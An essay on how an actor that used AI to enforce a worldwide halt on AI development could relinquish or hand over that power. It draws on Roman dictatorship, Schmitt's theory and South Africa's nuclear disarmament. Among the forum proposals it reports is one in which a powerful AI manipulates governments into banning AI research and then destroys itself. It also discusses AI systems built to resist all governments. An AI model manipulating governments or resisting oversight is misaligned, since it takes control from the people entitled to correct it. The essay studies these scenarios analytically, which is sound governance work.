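# Giving power back after an AI-enforced halt: sunset clauses, relinquishment and handover

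## What the intervention is and why its end is a problem

In a world-stabilizing intervention, one company, state or coalition of states uses advanced AI to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. The idea comes from the worry that somebody will soon build an AI system much more capable than people, that nobody will be able to control it, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose its say over the future. If the worry is justified, one careful developer doesn't help much, since a careless one can build an equally capable system a few months later. The careful developer, or the government behind it, would have to use its own AI to stop the others.

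If that worked, the actor that carried out the intervention (the holder) would have more power than any government has ever had. Most people who propose something like this state or imply that the power would be temporary, held under a mandate that has a purpose, a scope and a duration and ends when the danger has passed. They have written far less about how the mandate would end. No such holder exists in late 2026, when the best public models from the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are roughly equal in general capability.

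### Pivotal acts and the acute risk period

The older term for the intervention is *pivotal act*, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In 2015 he defined pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and he asked people not to broaden the term. Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), complained that people were using it for anything that delays AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by a few years or decades.

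A delay on its own doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition. One participant in the discussion under Raemon's post said a delay would qualify if it came with a second plan that could be completed in that time, or if it could last as long as necessary. The participant preferred the open-ended kind, arguing that plans to do something very novel within a set number of years often go wrong. That preference is sensible if the only aim is survival, but it leaves the halt without an end date, and somebody has to be in a position to keep it going.

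The strategy section of a 2017 MIRI fundraising appeal placed the act in a longer sequence, in which humanity would end the *acute risk period*, reflect, and only then choose its long-run future. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could cause a global catastrophe by building AI that no one controls. MIRI (2017) wanted to end it first because people who make irreversible decisions under that kind of time pressure will make them badly. A *stable period* would follow, in which humanity could improve its judgment and finish solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. MIRI wanted humanity to do this before working out what the best long-run future is and bringing it about, because it thought that people could say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to fix one conception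 of it in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

MIRI expected some project to build an AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities and give it a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks that would end the acute risk period. The project might be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration. MIRI's standards for it included "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up to the appeal, explained that trustworthy command meant, among other things, that non-technical leaders could not get in the way if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abort. Commitment to the common good included the moral humility not to rush to implement every idea that sounds good. These are reasonable standards for a project trying to end the acute risk period. But none of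 the eight steps in MIRI's list covers how the project gives up control once the stable period has begun, or identifies the "relevant actors" who get to do the reflecting.

The sequence no longer reflects MIRI's strategy. Even in 2017 it described how things might go well and was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI, though the follow-up had to correct several readers about this. In 2023 MIRI turned to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons: it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and policymakers and the public had been more receptive than it expected. Its technical governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI (2026) was still arguing for a prohibition in May 2026.

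### Decisive strategic advantage

To impose a halt on everyone else, an actor needs a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in capabilities large enough to overcome all its rivals together. In the usual story, this lead comes from AI research itself. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead compounds into a large one, and the leader uses it to develop weapons, cyberattacks and defenses that its rivals can't match. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements on the subject, describes the next step, in which the leader forcibly stops all other AI programs, by threat or attack, and its dominance becomes permanent.

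An AI-enforced halt may never happen. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) stresses that the leader would have to push the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below an unacceptable level, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against those only slightly behind, and that a rival can stay close by stealing the leader's model. If these doubts are right, no one will gain the power to enforce a halt, and the question of giving it back will not arise.

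If they are wrong, the lead can't end in the usual way. Technological leads normally end because others catch up. Patell and Guest find some comfort in this, because a rival who expects America's advantage to be temporary needs less reassurance about how America will use it. But the purpose of the intervention is to prevent others from catching up, so a holder that does its job properly also removes what would otherwise have limited its time in power.

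### Why destroying the chips once is not enough

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI systems. He chose it partly to be frank about how alarming any such act would be. In the discussion under the post *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, one participant liked a version in which the AI melts every GPU and then shuts down. Another replied that this wouldn't count as a pivotal act because people would build more GPUs, so the AI would have to keep melting them until the situation improved.

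The system would also have to survive the reaction, because people were using those chips and would try to stop whatever was destroying them. According to the reply, either the world's governments have to accept the arrangement or the system has to be very hard to stop. The reply added in parentheses that somebody does eventually need to be able to stop it, or most of the value of the future is lost. These two requirements are hard to meet together, because the system has to resist every government on Earth for as long as the danger lasts and then yield to the right people. Its designers have to build in both properties before anyone knows when the danger will end.

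A treaty could be enforced without an AI of this kind, and MIRI's draft agreement shows how much work this would take. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the pause might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. The halt therefore has to be global, and it might have to last for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors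 would have to consider any organization in the world that could spend that much on computers.

The enforcers' job also grows over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of capability halves every year. After ten years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ at the start, since ten halvings make a factor of roughly a thousand. To keep the same capability out of reach, the enforcers would have to lower the ceiling to about 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The alternative is to stop algorithms from improving. The draft restricts research for this reason and uses interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. The enforcers therefore have to monitor either smaller and smaller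 computers or what researchers think about, so their power seems unlikely to shrink with time.

An institution that can enforce a halt everywhere, against the will of any state, is close to a world government, whatever its official name. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the broader term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* argues that regulation, which some people prefer because it sounds milder, would also need an entity with a great deal of control if it were to reliably prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The post gives one example with no central controller, an article so clear and so readily shared that nobody who read it could build a dangerous AI by accident.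 The example is valid in principle, but nobody has such an article, and it would have to reach everyone capable of building AI, both then and later.

If the holder gives up its power early, others can rebuild the chips and resume the race, perhaps with better algorithms. If it waits until giving up power is certainly safe, it may wait forever. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable".

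### Does the intention already do harm?

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that a laboratory planning to burn the world's GPUs does damage before it burns any. Other laboratories fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders on a large scale, and its chief executive has to worry that one of them will leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive to serve their own idea of the greater good. The hiring problem also affects the handover, because the staff who carried out the intervention would later have to give up the power, and the laboratory would have picked them for their readiness to override other people's objections.

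Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Critch's use of "safer" conflates two things. A project that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to *cause* a catastrophe, but a catastrophe may still be more likely to *follow* if some less careful project then builds an uncontrollable AI. He compared this to the American drug regulator's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of tests. Bensinger also thought it unwise to stigmatize the idea of pivotal acts, since humanity might need one. The strength of his argument depends on how likely disaster is by default, and he thought it very likely. His argument doesn't really answer Critch's point about fear between laboratories. Another participant tried to answer it by arguing that a laboratory with an aligned AGI would take the AGI's advice on whether to act, so the laboratory's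 earlier attitude wouldn't matter. But rivals respond to that attitude during the race, before there is any AGI to give advice.

Critch would rather see many institutions reach the same result together, which he calls a pivotal process. In his example, several states and companies each build part of a worldwide "AI immune system", including devices that physically shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to countries that refused monitoring, who would control the drones that enforced it, and whether anyone was "quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens". These are fair questions, and they apply at least as strongly to Yudkowsky's own example. Dividing the work among several owners does change the problem of ending the system, because no single owner can shut it all down or make it permanent by refusing to leave.

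### An AI that stops and an AI that stays

Much depends on whether the AI carries out one task and shuts down or remains in charge of what follows.

An AI that acts once leaves no machine ruler behind, which is its great attraction. But it can't correct anything that goes wrong later, so it has to get everything right in advance. One participant in the discussion under *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* tried to address this with a scenario in which a powerful AI concludes that it can't guarantee its own good behavior, manipulates the major governments into banning AI research, shows them convincingly that it could have done much worse, and destroys itself. The person replying found this interesting and asked for a fuller version, but was much more critical of a cruder scenario from the same participant, in which a hostile AI tries to take over, narrowly fails, and frightens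 the major powers into a ban. They replied that governments that had watched this happen might well decide to build their own AI, and that the chance of the hoped-for outcome was probably less than 10%. In both scenarios the ban has to last, and people would have to enforce it. If enforcement continues after the AI stops, power has passed to whoever runs the enforcement.

An AI that stays in place can correct its mistakes and adjust to new ones. It will also do much more than its original task, and someone has to decide how much more. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a global overseer with a limited term, is one such proposal. Others would instead put an interim international project in charge of the AI.

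### Reasons to give the power back, and the reason not to

Most of the people who live under the intervention will not have agreed to it. An emergency arguably excuses this because there is no time to ask them, but in a successful stable period there is plenty of time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) list international legitimacy among the advantages of a coordinated halt, and the breaking of international norms among the drawbacks of an American project to control AI unilaterally. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with a harmful regime or harmful values, as high for the American project and medium even for the halt, which they prefer.

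Mistakes are also harder to correct under a singleton. When one state among many ruins its economy, Bostrom points out, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and its reformers have better examples to copy. None of this can happen when a singleton goes bad, because it has no neighbors. It could partly make up for this by keeping a variety of societies within itself, but that depends on its being a good singleton in the first place.

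The holder may also be wrong about what is worth wanting, and MIRI itself says everyone is currently too ignorant to settle that question. Even a holder that sincerely declines to choose humanity's future decides who takes part in reflecting on it and which options stay open in the meantime, so the longer it stays in power, the more of that future it chooses by default.

The argument against ending the intervention is that the danger could come back. People would still know how to build powerful AI and would still have reasons to build it before someone else does. A world of many independent powers would again have the arms races that a singleton can prevent. If the alignment problem is still unsolved, an early exit could lose everything the intervention saved, and no later correction would be possible. A holder of power could sincerely believe that giving it up is too dangerous, and be right.

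This is a reason for someone to keep enforcing the halt, but not for that someone to be the original holder. *Relinquishment* is when the holder gives up its power, whoever receives it, and *handover* is when it transfers that power to a named recipient. A handover lets the halt outlast the holder, provided that the recipient can enforce the halt equally well and is no more likely to abuse the power. Someone must still judge when the halt can end, and MIRI expects regulators to have difficulty telling when it is safe to proceed. While the holder remains in place, it makes that judgment, and it has both the best information about the danger and the most to lose from declaring the danger over.

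## Emergency power that restores an order and emergency power that founds one

Since the Roman Republic, emergency rulers have promised to leave when the danger passes, and some have. Whether such a promise makes sense depends partly on where the power came from. If an existing government lends someone power for a crisis, that government is still there afterwards to take it back. A ruler who has overthrown the old government, or who never had one above them, must first create an institution that can take the power.

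Carl Schmitt named these two situations in *Dictatorship* (Schmitt, 2014), first published in German in 1921. He was a constitutional lawyer who had helped administer martial law in Munich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts that he sided with the Nazis after 1933, but legal scholars who reject his politics still use the distinction.

Carl Schmitt defined dictatorship as the use of state power, free of legal restrictions, to resolve an abnormal situation such as a war or a rebellion. In a *commissarial dictatorship*, the existing constitutional order gives the dictator a mandate, and the dictator acts within that order to restore normal conditions. In a *sovereign dictatorship*, the dictator sets the whole legal order aside and intends to replace it. Schmitt's example of a sovereign dictator was a national assembly after a revolution, when the old constitution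 has gone and the new one is not yet in force.

A sovereign dictator has no formal authorization, because no procedure is left that could grant it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims instead to act in the name of the people, who have a right to give themselves a constitution. The governments of the French Revolution made this claim while ruling by dictatorial methods.

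Schmitt expected both kinds of dictatorship to end. Docupedia's *Dictatorship* quotes part of a 1921 line in which he required a dictatorship to depend on pursuing a concrete result, and regarded one that never makes itself unnecessary as ordinary despotism. Other people can see when the old order works again and a commissarial dictator has finished, but a sovereign dictator finishes when the new order is ready, and he is the one building it.

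### The Roman dictatorship

The model for commissarial dictatorship is an office of the Roman Republic. The Romans elected two consuls each year, and each could veto the other. This protected them from a new king, but it could leave them without a working government during an invasion. *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances* (Ferejohn and Hills, 2012) gives the usual account of the remedy. At the Senate's request, the consuls handed command to a dictator and served under him for six months at most. One consul named the dictator in a ritual at night and did not need the other's consent. Since the consuls lost power by agreeing that there was an emergency, they had little reason to invent one.

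A Roman dictator was appointed for a specific task, such as fighting a war, holding elections, or driving a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius, who had been appointed to drive the nail, began raising troops for a war he wanted to lead. His opponents forced him to resign before he could march, and he faced prosecution the following year. A dictator needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury, and the consuls and the tribunes (officials who protected the common people) stayed in office alongside him.

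The six-month limit on Roman dictatorships was probably not absolute. Van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* cites the legal historian Marc de Wilde, who found that six of the ninety-four recorded dictators seem to have stayed well beyond six months. No surviving source mentions a dispute about it. The main rule was probably that a dictator should leave as soon as the job was done, and later writers, above all the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, turned this into an absolute time limit. Dictators could also alter the constitution, and the political theorist Nomi Lazar counts seven whose laws significantly changed the structure of government.

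The sources report no abuse of the Roman dictatorship before the first century BC. Van den Berge credits this largely to *fides publica*, or public good faith, a duty with legal, moral and religious force. A better statute alone cannot reproduce that kind of restraint.

Machiavelli gave the classic defense of the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*. He wrote that the office "did good, and not harm" to Rome, and that Caesar became a tyrant through ambition and the loyalty of his soldiers, whatever title he used. Proper dictators, he argued, served for a limited time and could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. Machiavelli also thought that a republic with no lawful way of acting quickly would either perish by obeying its laws or have to break them. Once people had broken the laws for a good purpose, he warned, others would use the same excuse for a bad one. His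 argument is an objection to leaving an AI-enforced halt outside the law on the ground that no law could anticipate it.

Machiavelli knew that appointing officials lawfully did not ensure that they would give power back. In 451 BC, according to tradition, the Romans appointed ten men for a year to write a code of laws, and the board that followed them refused to leave when its own year was up. Machiavelli thought this happened because the Romans had suspended the consuls and tribunes to make room for the ten, whereas a dictator had consuls, tribunes and a Senate watching him.

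### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Their wars had moved overseas, where governors with long commands could handle them. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. With no consul in the city, an interim magistrate proposed a law and an assembly passed it. The law made Sulla dictator "to write laws and reconstitute the state", and set no term. It also ratified what he had already done, including the proscriptions, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill.

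Sulla rewrote the constitution, notably weakening the tribunes, and then gave up the dictatorship by 79 BC. He fits neither of Schmitt's categories neatly. An existing assembly commissioned him, as it would a commissarial dictator, but it commissioned him to found a new order and could hardly have refused.

Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC to hold elections, then for about a year from 48, then for a ten-year term from 46, and early in 44 he became dictator for life. Each appointment had some legal form, and the early ones resembled what Romans had done before. Caesar reportedly said that Sulla, by resigning the dictatorship, showed he did not know the ABC of politics.

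After Caesar's assassination, Mark Antony had the dictatorship abolished, but this did not restore the Republic. In 22 BC a delegation of senators begged Augustus, who by then controlled Rome, to become dictator. He refused because his informal authority was already sufficient and the title would only have made people hate him.

### Can emergency power be contained?

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought that modern democracies could learn from the older Roman practice. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that no form of government survives if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. For him, the practical question was therefore how to keep dictatorship constitutional, and he listed eleven conditions for doing so.

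An emergency dictatorship must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order. Someone other than the future dictator must decide to begin it, and before it starts, the government must make specific provision for ending it. While it lasts, the dictator must follow legal requirements, restrict rights and change procedures no more than the crisis demands, and adopt no measure that is permanent in character or effect. The people who run it should represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the existing order, and they must remain answerable for everything they do. Someone other than the dictator must also decide when to end it. It must not outlast the crisis, and the return to earlier conditions must be as complete as possible.

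*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004), a comparison of emergency powers in different constitutions, stresses the Roman principle that the body that declares an emergency should not be the one that exercises the emergency power. Otherwise a government can enlarge its own authority by announcing a danger. This principle would disqualify an AI laboratory that declares, based on its own tests, that it has to stop everyone else. Even if the tests were accurate, the laboratory would gain power by reporting them, so outsiders would have reason to discount its findings.

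The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben doubts that any such conditions can hold. He argues that the state of exception has changed from a provisional measure into "a technique of government" (quoted in Azure 2007). *From Schmitt to Foucault* notes that Agamben's Roman archetype is the *iustitium*, a proclamation that brought the law to a standstill. A dictator held an office with a task and could resign from it, whereas a standstill of the law only leaves a gap that whoever has power can fill for as long as it lasts.

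Lazar attacks the same idea from the opposite side. She thinks there is no gap, because even under extreme emergency powers, colleagues, courts, customs and concern for their reputations restrain officials much as they do in normal times. She would have us examine who can obstruct whom at each point instead of looking for a moment when the exception begins or ends.

Schmitt's career gives Agamben some support. He began by separating dictatorship from Caesarism, the rule of a popular strongman, but had merged the two by the end of the Weimar Republic, according to *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2013). But if exceptions always spread, it is hard to explain why none of the dictators in Rome's 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC kept the office. Lazar's account explains this better, but it is less reassuring about the intervention than about Rome. The restraints she describes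 work on people who need the cooperation of others, and a holder with a decisive strategic advantage might need very little.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions about any proposed holder of emergency power: who appoints the holder, who declares the emergency, what stays in force during it, and who can end it.

*Who appoints* matters because an appointing body can attach terms. But appointment by such a body isn't enough to ensure that power is returned, as shown by the ten lawgivers and by the Enabling Act that the German parliament passed for Hitler in 1933.

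It is often better to ask who declares an emergency than what should count as one. Schmitt argued that nobody can list future emergencies in advance, so the law can at most settle who decides. One can accept this and still reject his conclusion that whoever decides stands above the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a legal system can give a particular institution the authority to decide, as it does in ordinary cases.

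The question of what stays in force covers both the institutions that can watch the holder of emergency power and the limits on the holder's task. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution gave the president emergency powers and left the details to a later law, which parliament never passed. In the early 1920s governments used the article with some success against insurrections and hyperinflation. Schmitt himself warned in 1924 that delaying the detailed law was dangerous. A mandate for the intervention would have the same defect if it left its scope to be settled once the danger was under control, since the holder would by then be the one deciding that scope.

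On *who can end it*, Schmitt later argued that neither parliament nor the courts could determine when a crisis was over. Ferejohn and Hills reply that reducing the risk of an unchecked executive may be worth some loss of efficiency. They suggest strict time limits, or a forum where the executive must publicly justify its decrees, with the power to cancel them or even remove the executive. The forum helps only if the executive has to obey it, so the test for a holder of advanced AI must cover who is able to stop the enforcement as well as who is entitled to.

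| | Who appoints? | Who declares the emergency? | What stays in force? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictator before 202 BC | A consul | The Senate, with the consuls | Senate, consuls and tribunes | The dictator, under strong pressure to resign |
| Sulla | An assembly in no position to refuse | Sulla | Whatever he chose to keep | Sulla |
| Company acting alone | The company | The company | Other people's laws, on paper | The company's leaders |
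| State acting under its own law | Its legislature or executive | Its legislature, if the law separates the roles | Its own constitution | Its voters, legislature and courts, if the executive obeys |
| Coalition acting under a treaty | The member states | A treaty body, if separate from the enforcers | The treaty and the members' constitutions | The members, if they control the AI |

A company acting alone fails all four tests. Even if its directors followed every internal procedure, shareholders can't authorize them to disable other people's computers, let alone another country's. No court could enforce the law against the company if it chose to resist, even though the laws would still be on the books and the company could say it had only stopped a few dangerous projects. The company might also have decent leaders, a careful charter and staff who would refuse to go along with an abuse. These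 are real restraints, as Lazar would say, but the company chose them and can replace them.

Suppose a state does well on every test at home. Its legislature declares the emergency, directs the executive to carry out the halt for two years, keeps the courts open and holds elections on time. For its citizens, this looks like commissarial dictatorship of the Roman sort, or something milder. But foreigners are subject to the same power, even though they appointed no one and can't vote the government out.

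The closer Roman parallel is the proconsul, the governor of a distant province. Van den Berge describes him as ruling his province more or less like a dictator, without serious counter-power, although he held a regular commission from Rome. Sulla and Caesar both brought their armies home from commands of this kind. A state that enforces the halt abroad would be building the same sort of power, and its own citizens might realize too late that it can also be used against them. Until then, they may not want to end it because they enjoy their country's dominance over every other.

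A coalition acting under a treaty comes closest to passing. Its members can have one body declare the emergency and another carry out the enforcement, and they can put the scope and term in writing. But the halt has to cover states that haven't agreed to the treaty and aren't bound by it, so the coalition's power over them is uncommissioned. And if one member supplies the AI and keeps control of it, the others can vote to end the mandate but can't enforce the vote. Such a coalition would formally pass the fourth test, though in practice it would resemble the state acting alone.

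### Is a unilateral holder always a sovereign dictator?

There is an argument that a company or state acting alone becomes a sovereign dictator whatever it intends. It runs as follows:

1. A commissarial dictator holds power by commission from an order that already has authority over the people subject to that power.
2. The intervention makes everyone on Earth subject to the holder's power.
3. No existing body has authority over everyone on Earth, so none can give the commission.
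4. Anyone who holds extraordinary power without a commission is a sovereign dictator.
5. A unilateral holder is therefore a sovereign dictator, however modest its intentions.

The first premise follows from the definition. The second still holds if the halt restricts only the people who build advanced AI, because anyone with enough computers could become one of them, and a holder able to stop them all could also do much else.

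The third premise is too strong. The United Nations Security Council can impose binding measures on every member state and authorize force if it finds a threat to peace and none of its five permanent members uses a veto. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. So it could, at least formally, commission something like the intervention. It is unlikely to do so, since the United States and China both have vetoes and each would have to trust the holder. The weaker claim that nobody *has* commissioned the holder is enough for the argument, and it is true by definition of a holder that acts unilaterally.

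The fourth premise is the main problem. Schmitt's sovereign dictator intends to create a new order and claims to do so in the people's name. A laboratory that wants only to stop the race, and claims to speak for nobody, does neither. Having no superior is not enough to make a ruler a dictator either, since Schmitt treated the absolute monarchs of early modern Europe as sovereigns who ruled by their own authority. On his definitions, someone who holds power unilaterally for so limited a purpose is perhaps better described as a usurper with conservative aims.

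The argument can be repaired by considering what the holder would have to restore. A Roman dictator who had driven off an invader could hand back the city as it was, because the old order had not caused the invasion. Under the order that precedes an AI halt, anyone with enough chips may build a dangerous AI, so restoring that order brings the danger back. As long as that is true, the holder can't finish its task without leaving something new behind, such as a permanent inspectorate, and it will be founding an order even if it would rather not. The exception would be if researchers solved the alignment problem so thoroughly, and made the solution so cheap to use, that the old freedom to build AI became safe. The holder could then withdraw and leave every government as it found it. Whether a unilateral holder has to be a sovereign dictator therefore depends on whether the danger can be removed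 or only contained, which nobody knows yet.

Sulla resigned even though he had an unlimited term, a mandate to rewrite the constitution and no rival who could remove him. His resignation is a counterexample to any claim that such a holder would stay forever, but it does not refute the argument, which concerns the source of his power rather than how long he would keep it. People who want the power returned should therefore not treat the label "sovereign dictator" as a prediction that the holder will stay.

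But Sulla left on his own terms. He had killed his leading enemies, he had immunity for what he had done, and his new constitution was in place. Part of that settlement lasted barely a decade, because the consuls of 70 BC, one of whom had been his general, restored the tribunes' powers, though the precedent he set by seizing Rome with an army outlasted it. He could also leave because the order he had founded was supposed to run without him, whereas a halt on AI fails as soon as nobody enforces it.

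Approval given afterwards might supply the missing commission. The legal theorist Oren Gross, whose work van den Berge discusses, has proposed something similar within a single country. Under his proposal, officials may break the law when they believe an emergency requires it, but they must then openly admit what they did, and the public decides whether to excuse them. This leaves the law itself intact and gives officials a reason to hesitate, since they can't be sure the public will excuse them.

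However, people must be free to reach either verdict, and the assembly that passed the law ratifying Sulla's killings was not. It had just watched him win a civil war, and refusing would only have endangered those who refused. Most approval that a holder could obtain after the intervention would have the same weakness. Governments might endorse the intervention out of fear, or because the alternative was a return to the race. To count for much, the approval would have to come from people who could refuse safely, who knew what the holder had done and was able to do, and whose refusal would end its power. Some kind of world convention might be able to give such approval.

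If those conditions held, the approval still could not make the original act a commissioned one, but it could create a commission from that day on, with a defined task, an expiry date and a body entitled to end it. That would be worth more than a pardon, because the holder would for the first time have an outside authority to answer to and somebody to give the power back to.

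## What must be given up: office, capability and knowledge

Even when somebody exists to take the power back, the holder still has to give it up, and it can surrender each part of its power separately. It has a *formal office*, such as the post of enforcer under a treaty. It has *control of the AI system*, which includes the authority to instruct it, the passwords, and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). It has *physical means*: chips, data centers, weapons and a surveillance network. It also has the *knowledge* to rebuild all of these, held in documents and in its employees' heads.

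Giving up the office alone changes very little. Suppose a company transfers its office to a treaty body but keeps the passwords. If the treaty body orders the AI to let a hospital reopen its computing cluster and the company disagrees, the AI will obey the company. A company that also gives up the passwords but keeps its data centers and a copy of the weights can start the system again. If it keeps only the knowledge, it has to rebuild the system, which takes longer.

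A holder has relinquished its power when it can neither use nor recover it without the consent of people who are free to refuse. The test for recovery needs a time limit, because a skilled group could eventually rebuild almost anything. Let R be the time the former holder needs to recover the power, D the longest it could work on this unnoticed, and S the time others would then need to stop it. The relinquishment holds if R is greater than D + S. For example, if inspectors visit every six months, a former holder that could restore its AI in three months hasn't given it up, because it could finish between visits.

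This excludes delegation. A president who puts a general in charge of the AI but can dismiss the general next week has not given up power. It also excludes retirement with influence, where a founder resigns but the engineers still consult the founder before every important decision. Augustus held power in much the same way after refusing the dictatorship. Destroying the capability counts as relinquishment but not as a handover, and it ends the halt unless people can enforce it by other means.

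### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily gave them up, which makes it the best historical test of what outsiders can verify. In November 1989, when its government decided to stop production, it had six complete devices and the uranium core of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in February 1990. Engineers removed the highly enriched uranium (uranium with enough uranium-235 for a bomb), melted it down, and returned all of it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991. Ten days later South Africa signed an agreement opening all its nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inventory it submitted in October listed the uranium but did not mention the weapons program.

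The inspectors had to judge whether that inventory was complete. In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they reported that they had found "no evidence" of anything missing. They had visited a military site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a metal building that the air force said was a store and workshop, and they found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa never carried out a test there, but it had prepared two shafts at the site for underground tests in the 1970s.

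South Africa also kept the bombs, without their uranium. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the later inspections, writes in a technical history for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) that it stored them in case it wanted to restart the program. For about eighteen months, therefore, it had surrendered the material but kept the rest of the weapons, the design documents and many of the people. De Klerk told parliament about the program on 24 March 1993. He had ordered the destruction of its documents a week earlier, and Kelley reports that staff were still burning papers on the day of the speech.

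The IAEA's main method was bookkeeping. An enrichment plant sorts uranium-235 without creating any, so the amount that goes in over the plant's lifetime should equal the total that comes out in the enriched product and the depleted waste. A gap could mean a hidden stock of bomb material or bad measurements. South Africa's managers had thought the depleted uranium had little financial value and had no formal program for controlling its measurement, although it made up a large part of the balance. For example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 400 tonnes of depleted uranium would leave 40 kilograms of uranium-235 uncertain, enough for a bomb.

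The inspectors found a gap in 1992. They narrowed it by examining thousands of operating records, some from the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years. They also compared the declared output with what the plant could have produced, given its shutdowns and operating data. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), written after 22 missions and more than 150 site inspections, judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts were consistent.

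The inspectors matched the serial numbers on surviving weapon parts against logbooks and handwritten dismantling lists, but no such lists existed for the demonstration device or the experimental models. They counted a part as destroyed if its critical dimensions could no longer be measured or reproduced, if its function was unrecognizable, or if repairing it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. That is a sensible standard for hardware, but its value depends on how quickly the owner can build another part. An owner with a good factory and experienced designers could meet the standard and have a replacement within weeks.

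Verifying South Africa's nuclear disarmament took almost two decades. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the fate of the weapons and their material was clear within six months and that the IAEA finished checking the initial inventory by 1995. The IAEA revisited the main sites in 2004 and then ended its special monitoring. Olli Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use.

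Some doubt remained, partly because South Africa had destroyed so much evidence before the inspectors knew about the program. It had also agreed with the IAEA in advance that inspectors would not investigate its foreign suppliers. The African National Congress, which was about to win power, was suspicious of de Klerk's announcement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. South African History Online reports that some independent researchers still question whether the government disclosed all the uranium it had produced. The IAEA made later checks harder by losing its own day-to-day files in the late 1990s and shredding some of them after they were found.

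South Africa also kept its weapons-grade uranium, which Carnegie Endowment (2004) put at about 330 kilograms, under IAEA inspection. R would still have been fairly short if the government had expelled the inspectors, but other countries accepted this because they trusted the government.

A hidden South African bomb nevertheless seems very unlikely. Enriched uranium is hard to make, and making it leaves years of records that must be consistent. South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. An audience that doesn't want to accept proof can still reject it. Kelley recalls that in 2003, when inspectors had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear program, the United States kept pressing them to declare minor issues unsettled.

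### Copies that nobody can count

Inspectors in Libya took away nuclear weapon drawings that the country had obtained from Pakistan. Kelley writes that it is "impossible to answer" whether these were the only copies. An AI's weights pose the same problem. If a holder has twelve copies and inspectors watch it destroy eleven, it has lost almost nothing.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes verifying that weights have been deleted as an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. During training, developers also run many copies on different machines and save many intermediate versions. Secure hardware helps against thieves, but a developer can extract weights from its own hardware much more easily than an outsider can. The study therefore recommends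 continued surveillance of any developer that has built a catastrophically dangerous model, and warns that even this may not be enough.

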